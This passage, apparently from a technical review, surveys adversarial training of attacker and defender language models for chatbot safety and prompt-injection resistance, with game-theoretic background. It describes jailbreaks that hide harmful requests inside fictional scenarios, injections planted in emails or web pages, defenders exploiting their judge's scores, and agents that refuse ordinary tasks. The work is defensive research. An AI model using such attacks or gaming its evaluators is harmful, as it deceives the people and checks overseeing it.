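When a request is harmless, AdvGame's defender wins by complying, and its attacker wins if the defender deflects. The attacker therefore succeeds by making harmless requests look harmful or harmful ones look harmless, rather than by simply confusing the defender.

Self-RedTeam's rewards are less vulnerable to gibberish than the argument suggests. When the defender responds with gibberish, the attacker loses h points because the response isn't harmful, but gains r because the defender failed to refuse. The total of −h + r is better for the attacker than the −h − r it gets after a refusal, but worse than the h + r it gets after a harmful answer.

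AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models. At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a seed request and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge model picks the better reply to each version. It then compares the two winning replies to decide which version was the better attack, so the attacker has to succeed against the defender's stronger answers. A version that changes the seed's meaning loses automatically. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then makes each winner more likely relative to the loser. The judge only has to choose between two replies, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single reply.

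### How the penalty breaks the tie

Both players also pay a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from their reference models. If R(y) is the reward for giving reply y to a particular prompt, the ideal defender chooses that reply with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. As in the regularised games discussed earlier, the penalty makes this defender unique, and the best attacker against it is unique too.

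The formula applies to every prompt separately, so it rules out a tie between refusing everything and refusing only harmful requests. If helping with a harmless request scores 0.5 more than refusing, and β is 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, the ideal defender's odds of helping rather than refusing are e⁵, or about 148, times the reference model's. The attacker's penalty keeps some probability on every prompt that the attacker's reference model might write, so refusing a harmless one always lowers the defender's expected score.

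Even this idealised defender never reduces the probability of a harmful reply to zero if the reference model might give one. If that reply scores 1 less than a refusal, its odds relative to refusing fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but an extremely persistent attacker could still get it.

### What AdvGame achieved

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdvGame cut the attack success rate on disguised WildJailbreak requests from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 41.1%. AdvGame also lowered compliance with disguised harmless requests from 100% to 94.4%, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam.

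Paulus and colleagues also attacked the trained Qwen defenders with search programs that adapt their prompts to the target. Two of these programs write readable prompts. The success rate of one fell from 45.0% on the original model to 7.2%, and that of the other fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. A third program, which searches for unreadable strings of characters, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam. The KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender did not train against such strings.

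The Llama defender was less successful. The success rate of attacks on it in WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but its compliance with disguised harmless requests also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which wrote too few harmless requests that looked like attacks for the defender to learn to recognise them.

Other Llama defenders came closer to refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues trained one with numerical scores and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same input. Only 1.5% of attacks on it succeeded, but it complied with just 45.6% of disguised harmless requests. LifelongSA, an earlier method, alternates between training an attacker and training a defender. Its defender had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, 0.1%, but complied with only 11.2% of disguised harmless requests.

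### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

AdvGame generates its training prompts and replies with a running average of each model's weights instead of the latest weights. The final attacker and defender also use averaged weights. Averaging can work here because each version of a model differs only a little from the last.

In experiments with the Qwen model, Paulus and colleagues removed or replaced one part of their method at a time. But the GRPO version differs in more than one way, since it also uses numerical scores.

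| Version | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Attack success rate, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| No weight averaging | 49.5% | 19.9% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 22.3% | 14.9% |

Weight averaging made the biggest difference. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it, each model overfits to the latest changes and training becomes unstable. Training the attacker helped much less, and made almost no difference on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from stable training and a reliable judge rather than from an attacker that keeps improving.

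The scoring experiment also shows why a rising reward is poor evidence of progress. When the judge scored each reply separately, both players' validation rewards looked better than in the full method. But those rewards came from a different judge, and the defender did worse on the safety benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the numerical scores. GRPO training fluctuated more than DPO and gave the defender lower rewards, although the researchers say better settings might fix this.

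### MAGIC and its equilibrium claim

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC also uses separate models but keeps opposite rewards for the main contest. An untrained attacker often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then took turns training for 15 steps while the other was frozen, starting with the defender.

MAGIC's rewards have the same form as Self-RedTeam's, with h = 1 and r = 0.5. With these values, if the defender can't tell whether a request is harmless, and answering a harmful one would produce a harmful reply, it should answer only when the request is more than 75% likely to be harmless. MAGIC also sets the KL penalty to zero, so AdvGame's argument for a unique equilibrium doesn't apply. Wen and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is unique, or that some rule breaks ties.

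On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGIC cut the attack success rate on disguised WildJailbreak requests from 70.1% to 19.8%, while compliance with disguised harmless requests fell only from 99.2% to 96.8%. These figures can't be used to rank MAGIC against AdvGame because the papers use different judges. Attacks on Self-RedTeam's defender of the same size succeeded 44.2% of the time in the MAGIC paper, 41.1% in the AdvGame paper and 72.6% in the test of separate adapters.

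The full version of MAGIC was not the hardest to attack. Three simpler versions had lower attack success rates on WildJailbreak but refused more harmless requests:

| Version | Attack success rate | Compliance with disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker without initial attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |

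In these results, a skilled attacker that kept learning mainly helped reduce over-refusal. This may be because such an attacker is also better at making harmless requests look harmful, which teaches the defender that a suspicious style doesn't always mean a harmful purpose.

Wen and colleagues say that MAGIC's game gradually settles into an equilibrium. They saved attackers and defenders at several stages of training and tested them against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, but later versions had increasing trouble finding effective attacks. This shows that their attacker had stopped improving under their training method, but an equilibrium requires that no attacker could do better.

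Their other tests suggest that better attacks existed. On 600 requests, the trained attacker succeeded against MAGIC's defender 9.0% of the time and an untrained one 10.5%. The difference could be chance, but the trained attacker showed no advantage. On the HarmBench requests, one adaptive search program succeeded 35.6% of the time and another 54.7%. At the equilibrium in the theorem, no prompt would succeed.

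Some of those successes may reflect a disagreement between judges. The theorem defines safety by the training reward, which came from the classifier Qwen3Guard, whereas GPT-4o judged the search programs' results. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the two judges gave similar attack success rates for the original Qwen model, 25.0% and 25.6%. After MAGIC training, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scoring, but the defender may also have learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard in particular.

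## When one side dominates or the attacker repeats itself

Attackers and defenders learn by comparing outcomes. If every attack fails, or every attack succeeds, the outcomes don't show which attacks or which of the defender's replies are better. The reward curves then go flat, as they would at an equilibrium, but neither player is learning. Learning can also stall while attacks keep succeeding, if the attacker has found one that works and sends the defender little else.

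### A discriminator that always wins

In the original generative adversarial network, the generator is trained to minimize log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated sample is real. The discriminator computes D from a raw score s as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. The size of the slope falls from 0.5 when D is 0.5 to 0.01 when D is 0.01, so the generator gets the weakest correction on its worst samples, which the discriminator confidently rejects.

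Goodfellow and colleagues recognized this problem in 2014 and suggested training the generator to maximize log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.99 for the rejected sample. But the generator's gradient also depends on how s changes with the sample, so a discriminator that gives every nearby fake the same low score provides no direction under either loss.

Words are discrete, so a generator can't move one slightly towards real data. Text generators are therefore usually trained with the discriminator's output as a reward. SeqGAN (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) rewarded finished sentences this way and estimated the value of unfinished ones from several random completions. If the discriminator scores nearly every sentence close to zero, the rewards barely differ and the generator learns little from them. SeqGAN reduced this risk by first training its generator on real text with ordinary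 next-word prediction. The student model that Ye and colleagues trained in 2025 needed a similar warm-up.

### Disengagement in coevolution

Researchers who evolve programs ran into the same problem long before language models. In competitive coevolution, two populations reproduce with random mutations, and each individual's chance of reproducing depends on how often it beats members of the other population. *Disengagement* happens when one population gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. Within each population, all members then have the same score, so selection becomes random.

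Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied coevolution in games simple enough to follow by eye, where individuals are numbers. Noble, in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describes runs of a game where the larger number wins. With 25 individuals in each population and 15 opponents for each individual, both populations climbed to the maximum. With one opponent each, they periodically disengaged. A single contest usually can't separate an individual that beats 90% of its opponents from one that beats them all, because both will probably win. After 15 contests, the weaker one will have lost at least once 79% of the time.

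In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) had two populations of 100-bit strings compete, with the string containing more ones winning. Every string starts as all zeros. Mutation occasionally resets a bit, and the bias is the probability that the new value is a one. With a bias of 0.5 for both populations, competition drove both to 100 ones, although mutation alone would have taken them to about 50.

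They then made the game easier for the attackers by setting the probability to 0.75 for them and 0.25 for the defenders. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150. Soon every attacker was beating every defender, and from then on mutation determined how both populations changed. The attackers drifted up to about 75 ones and the defenders fell back to about 25. Even the attackers never reached the 100 ones that an even contest had produced.

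One remedy is to stop rewarding attackers for winning all the time. *Reduced virulence*, which Cartlidge and Bullock introduced in 2002, replaces an attacker's win rate x with the fitness

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where v is between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At v = 0.5, the fittest attacker is the one that wins half its contests, and an attacker that wins them all scores zero. The formula has to act before the populations separate completely, because attackers with equal win rates still get equal fitness.

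The right value of v depends on how lopsided the game is, so a later method adjusts it during the run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared that method with their own, which replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and some of the trailing population's worst members with its best. They ran 50 trials at each of 50 combinations of bias. Their method kept the populations engaged in every trial for 38 combinations, compared with 12 for the older method. Yet the defenders reached 100 ones about equally often under both methods, so keeping the contest close preserves a signal but doesn't ensure that the defenders can use it.

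### Groups with no successful attack

Language-model attackers can disengage in the same way. GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input, gives output i the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every reward in the group is the same, σ is zero and the formula is undefined, so programs set the advantages to zero and the group contributes no gradient from that reward.

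Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A group of eight gives no gradient with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸.

| Attack success rate | Groups of eight with no gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

At a success rate of 1%, the attacker would need groups of 69 attempts for an even chance that a group contains a success. A defender that generates eight replies to each prompt and replies safely 99% of the time also learns nothing from most of its groups, because all eight replies are usually safe.

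When a group contains a single success, that attack gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. In a group with four successes, each success gets only 1 and each failure gets −1. An attacker that rarely succeeds therefore goes for long stretches without a learning signal, with occasional large updates towards whatever happened to work.

Graded rewards leave the attacker without a learning signal less often, but the signal they add can be noise. If a judge scores seven failed attacks 0 and the eighth 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth the same advantage of 2.65, apart from the effect of a small constant that programs add to the denominator. The attacker then learns as strongly from an arbitrary difference in scoring as it would from a real success.

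If training includes a KL penalty, the penalty still acts when the advantages are zero. During a long run of failures, it can therefore pull the attacker back towards its untrained state, much as mutation pulled the disengaged populations back.

### Regret as a remedy for domination

An attacker that chooses the defender's environment can win by making the task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that builds mazes for an agent to navigate. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, it does best by walling off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

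Their method, PAIRED, adds a second navigating agent, called the *antagonist*, on the attacker's side. The agent that the developer wants to train is the *protagonist*. In a maze θ, the attacker's reward is the *regret*

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U_\theta(\text{protagonist})$$

where U is the reward each agent earns in that maze. The antagonist also tries to raise the regret, and the protagonist tries to lower it. With made-up numbers:

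| | Open room | Winding maze | Walled-off goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Antagonist's reward | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rewarding the attacker for regret leads it to choose a winding maze that the antagonist has solved but the protagonist fails. If it were rewarded only for the protagonist's failure, it would wall off the goal. When the agents earn more reward for finishing sooner, the attacker does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

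Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret at a Nash equilibrium if the attacker and antagonist are jointly playing a best response. The proof treats those two as one player whose payoff is the opposite of the protagonist's, so the minimax theorem applies. Without the condition on joint play, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

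Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against an attacker that only minimised their reward solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. In a separate test, the attacker applied forces to a one-legged hopping robot. Once it could push at full strength, the reward-minimising attacker drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training, while the PAIRED attacker left the task possible.

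An earlier version of this idea comes from coevolution. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a 1998 method by Ficici and Pollack that evolved a friendly and a hostile population against a population of tests. The method rewarded tests that the friendly population passed and the hostile one failed.

PAIRED can still break down, because the protagonist and antagonist can disengage from each other. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used PAIRED to train a car-racing agent. Early tracks favoured the antagonist so heavily that the protagonist never recovered. Regret ruled out impossible tracks, but the attacker could still earn it with very simple tracks that were useless for training, since the protagonist failed even those. The tracks became simpler after about two million training steps. After five million steps,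 the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy.

Mediratta and colleagues found a different fault in mazes, where the attacker had to set more than 169 parameters before it received any reward and often settled on a narrow range of designs. They tried increasing the bonus for randomness, replacing the trained attacker with a search procedure, and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the best existing methods on their tasks.

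### AdvGRPO

In chatbot safety games, the defender usually pulls ahead because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2026, presents AdvGRPO, a method that gives the attacker a head start. The attacker trains for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, before it trains with the defender. This raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% on one set of harmful requests. Removing a model's safety training was not usually enough to make it a good attacker.

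Co-training then lasts up to 500 steps. The attacker trains for ten steps while the defender is frozen, and they swap. Half the defender's requests are harmful and half harmless. GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It scores the defender's reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful request (a), harmful content (c) and detail (d), and the attacker's main reward is

$$\frac{a(c + d)}{200}$$

Multiplying by a means that an irrelevant reply earns the attacker nothing. But a relevant and detailed reply with no harmful content can still earn 0.5, so the reward doesn't measure harm alone. A separate score rewards attacker prompts that keep the original request's meaning, follow the assigned strategy and make sense, which gives the attacker something to learn from even when all its attacks fail.

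AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately before combining them. Suppose the scores in a group have standard deviations of 0.4 for attack success and 0.05 for prompt quality, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Adding the weighted scores before normalising would make differences in prompt quality count for about a sixteenth as much as differences in attack success. Normalising each score first makes them count for half as much, as intended.

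Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these choices by removing one at a time. They trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate across seeds. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts that differ in style from the attacker's.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
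| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Players swap every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

The full method has the lowest average in every column, but the results vary too widely for three seeds to show much. On WildJailbreak, removing the head start made the result 10.3 percentage points worse, a difference about as large as its standard error. The evidence is stronger on HarmBench, where the result was 2.2 points worse, roughly twice the standard error. Swapping every ten steps rather than every step made little difference on either test. None of the changes made the defender noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

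A larger attacker produced a more resistant defender. With the defender fixed at 7 billion parameters, increasing the attacker from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters lowered the attack success rate from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. It also lowered compliance with disguised harmless requests from 95.6% to 88.8%, so some of the gain may come from the defender refusing more often overall. Each figure comes from a single run.

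### Stable and unstable runs of the same algorithm

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO less stable than direct preference optimisation in AdvGame, and their GRPO defender was easier to attack. All versions of AdvGRPO trained stably, meaning the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout. GRPO can therefore work for co-training, but it's not clear what made the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the attacker's head start, the separate normalisation and the ten-step turns one at a time, and training remained stable each time. Other differences between the systems include the judge, the reward formula and AdvGRPO's use of small adapters rather than full retraining. Nobody has tested these one by one in both systems.

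AdvGRPO's stability does not make it the better method. On WildJailbreak, 21.2% of attacks succeeded against its best defender, compared with the 8.5% that Paulus and colleagues reported for AdvGame. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different attack success rates even for the untrained model, 85.9% in one and 69.6% in the other.

AdvGRPO's rewards settled after around 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the version of the defender saved when the attacker's reward first levelled off. They did this because they expected further training to overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks, not because they took the plateau as proof of an equilibrium.

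### Why reward maximisation narrows the attacker

An attacker may know many strategies and still gain by using only one. Suppose it uses strategy i with probability π_i and that strategy succeeds with probability s_i. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_i \pi_i s_i$$

The attacker's expected reward is highest when it always uses its most successful strategy, even if that strategy succeeds only one percentage point more often than the next best. In the filter game, too, if the defender blocks one attack better than the other, the attacker's best response is to send the weakly defended attack every time. Mode collapse can therefore occur even when the algorithm is working correctly, because the attacker can maximise its reward without giving the defender useful training, which would have to include both attacks.

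Chance reduces the variety of the attacker's strategies even when they are equally good. One strategy will happen to succeed more often in a given batch, and the update makes it more common. A strategy that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the training groups, so training no longer reinforces it, even though it works just as well.

A KL penalty slows this down but doesn't stop it. If two strategies succeed 90% and 60% of the time and the penalty is as strong as AdvGame's, the ideal attacker's odds of choosing the better one are still about 20 times the reference model's. The attacker still uses the weaker strategy sometimes, but the defender rarely trains against it.

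### Counting words and measuring distances

Researchers usually measure an attacker's variety in one of two ways. *Self-BLEU* compares each attack with others from the same attacker and counts the short sequences of words they share, so a high score means repetition. *Embedding distance* turns each attack into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs. A third quantity, *token entropy*, measures how widely the attacker spreads probability across possible next words.

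Bullwinkel and colleagues used all three to test remedies for AdvGRPO's loss of diversity. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps. The first had no remedy. The second received a bonus for token entropy whenever entropy fell too low. The bonus applied to the first five tokens because an attack's opening tends to set its strategy. The third used *on-policy entropy-flow optimisation* (OPEFO), which rescales updates so that increases and decreases in entropy balance. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per test request.

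| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The entropy bonus helped by these measures, but it lowered attack success by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw less improvement when they read the attacks. Without the bonus, the attackers almost always placed the request in the same kind of fictional story. With it, they used more settings, but nearly every attack still hid the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense.

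All three attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't measure how much variety is lost in co-training. When a defender learns to resist a repeated attack, that attack stops earning a reward, which may push the attacker to try others. This could be why Self-RedTeam's co-trained attacker was more varied than one trained against a fixed defender. But AdvGRPO's co-trained defenders remained weak against DAN, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the cause was a narrow range of training attacks.

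Work on text GANs had already shown that judging variety or quality alone is misleading. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia et al., 2018) compared adversarial text generators with ordinary language models while varying the *temperature*, a setting that makes word choices more or less random. Lower temperatures give better sentences but less variety. Across whole ranges of temperature, the ordinary models did better on both. The same check would be useful for AdvGRPO's entropy bonus, because sampling the attacker trained with no remedy at a higher temperature might add as much variety for the same loss of success.

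Word counts and distances between texts can misjudge how varied attacks are. They can overstate variety when two attacks use the same trick in different words, and understate it when attacks with different tricks look alike because both mention the same email address and account number. An attacker rewarded for distance can also raise its score without finding new tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an earlier attacker, RL-Hammer, satisfied its diversity reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the same criticism of embedding and token distances, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes low diversity as a general limitation of attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

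### More attacks and a weaker agent

He and colleagues tested whether this repetition harms the defender. They studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Developers commonly train an attacker against the agent, save every injection that works, and then retrain the agent on those injections. This procedure has only one round, so it is simpler than co-training, but it isolates how the attacks affect the defender.

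They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, which uses the kind of entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed. Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and made 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and made 4,282.

He and his colleagues then retrained the agent on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating its own actions from runs without an injection. They tested it on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using one set of ready-made injections and two search programs that could revise an injection about 250 times per task. None of these attacks had appeared in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and includes PIPETTE, their own attacker.

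| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described the result as more attacks leaving agents easier to hijack. PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40. In the fourth, PISmith's agent was ahead by one task. The only large gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about 6% of the time if the two sets of results were independent. The tasks were also unusually hard because,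 as Zorz points out, He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model.

The experiment suggests that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value as training data. It doesn't show that adding attacks makes an agent worse, because the collections came from different attackers with different batch sizes and rewards, and nobody added more copies to a single collection. PIPETTE collected the most injections, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and produced the most resistant agent in every setting.

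Some of the resistant agents had also become much less useful. An agent can resist hijacking by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE tries to measure the trick rather than the wording. A language model reads each successful injection and describes, without the details of the task, how it diverts the agent. The program converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and finds a small set of recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. A second language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new injection. After rescaling, this gives a score E between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns an extra reward of

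$$\text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded version of an old trick earns almost nothing extra, and neither does original nonsense that fails.

He and colleagues also used the score to look for mode collapse in the older attackers. Every 25 training steps, they checked how well the strategies found so far explained a set of injections from other sources. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE eventually reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps, even though its collection of strategies could only grow. He and colleagues think PISmith's repeated strategies crowded out the rare ones when the program summarised them. The score therefore depends partly on how often a strategy appears, as well as whether the attacker found it.

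The results in the table are consistent with better coverage making a better defender, though PIPETTE's collection also differs in size and in how the attacker sampled its attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) had tested a similar reward in June, training attackers with and without it. Defenders retrained on batches of attacks produced with the reward were less vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

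PIPETTE's full method also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words as well as on the final result. The retrained Qwen3-4B agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.9% before. Across three other models, the search programs hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 test tasks.

PIPETTE rebuilds its list of known strategies at regular intervals, because otherwise the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the extra reward for it indefinitely. It also keeps the old descriptions. Without them, the attacker could earn the reward again by returning to a strategy it had abandoned.

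## Cycling strategies and training against many opponents

Returning to an old strategy helps an attacker only if the defender has forgotten how to stop it. Defenders often forget because, when they train only against the latest attacker, they are not rewarded for stopping earlier ones. The two sides can then take turns beating each other for as long as training lasts, without either improving. Gradient steps can make players circle an equilibrium, but strategies can also cycle when each player finds an exact best response on every turn.

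### Three filters and three attacks

Suppose the defender can run one of three filters and the attacker can send one of three attacks. The table gives the success rate of each attack against each filter.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Filter B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter C | 100% | 50% | 0% |

These are the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors. Each filter stops one attack, catches half of another and misses the third.

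If the attacker and defender take turns, each training until it has the best response to its opponent's latest strategy, they can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. For example, if the defender starts with filter A, the attacker learns attack B. The defender then learns filter B, and the attacker switches to attack C. The defender learns filter C, and the attacker switches to attack A, which brings the defender back to filter A. The attack success rate falls to 0% every time the defender retrains and returns to 100% every time the attacker does. The defender's hundredth version is identical to its first, even though the training log shows it fixing every problem it meets.

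At the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time, and every attack succeeds half the time.

### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. The next table starts from filter A again and breaks ties alphabetically. Its last column shows how well the best attack does against a defender that picks at random from all the filters played up to that round.

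| Round | Filter | Attack | Times each filter has been used (A, B, C) | Best attack against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |
| 2 | B | C | 1, 1, 0 | 75% |
| 3 | C | A | 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| 4 | A | B | 2, 1, 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 | B | C | 2, 2, 1 | 60% |
| 6 | C | A | 2, 2, 2 | 50% |

After 100 rounds, the best attack succeeds 50.5% of the time against the mixture of filters. But the latest filter still cycles from A to B to C, and the next attack always gets through it. A developer who kept only the last filter would therefore gain nothing from the first 99 rounds.

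Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the mixtures approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but convergence can be very slow. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) constructed games with n strategies per player where, if ties break in the worst possible way, exploitability falls only like 1/T^(1/n) after T rounds. With ten strategies, halving exploitability takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

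### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presents the *double oracle* method, which keeps a short list of strategies for each player and solves the small game between the two lists. It then searches all strategies, including unlisted ones, for each player's best response to that solution. If a best response does better than the current solution, the method adds it to that player's list.

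Here is the method on the same three filters and attacks, starting with one of each:

| Round | Defender's solution | Attacker's solution | Success rate in the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0% | Attack B |
| 2 | A | B | 100% | Filter B |
| 3 | 1/3 A, 2/3 B | 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 33% | Attack C |
| 4 | 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 1/3 B, 2/3 C | 67% | Filter C |
| 5 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 50% | Nothing |

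When neither player can improve by going outside its list, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. Before that, the small game's estimate of the attack success rate can be far off. In round 3 the estimate is 33%, but attack C, which isn't on the list yet, would succeed 83% of the time.

Double oracle saved no work here because the equilibrium uses every strategy. It helps most in large games whose equilibrium uses only a few strategies, though in the worst case it has to list every strategy in the game.

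### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can search every possible chatbot for an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced that search with reinforcement learning. Its method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), stores every trained model and estimates a payoff table by playing the stored models against each other. A *meta-solver* uses the table to assign each opponent a probability. The next model trains against opponents drawn with those probabilities and is then added to the collection.

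PSRO resembles different older methods depending on its meta-solver. A meta-solver that puts all the probability on the latest opponent produces the endless cycle of filters. Equal probabilities give something close to fictitious play, and probabilities taken from an equilibrium of the estimated table give double oracle.

Researchers train against many opponents partly because models trained together can overfit to each other. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents in small laser-tag games, then matched agents from different runs. The agents did much worse against these unfamiliar opponents, even though all the runs had used the same algorithm.

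The double-oracle version reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game if it has exact best responses and exact payoffs. Reinforcement learning provides neither, so when a new attacker fails to beat the stored defenders, either no attacker can or training did not find one that can.

The table also grows quickly. Twenty attackers and twenty defenders make 400 pairings. Testing each pairing with 100 attempts takes 40,000 attempts and still leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points in each success rate. Adding one more model to each side adds 41 pairings. Training usually takes more compute than testing, because each new attacker or defender requires a complete reinforcement-learning run. Lanctot and colleagues described a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once, which saves time but makes the responses less exact.

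Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied double oracle to simulated computer networks in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. Attackers and defenders repeatedly learned approximate best responses to each other's stored policies. To make each response cheaper to train, the researchers added a reward for progress during an episode:

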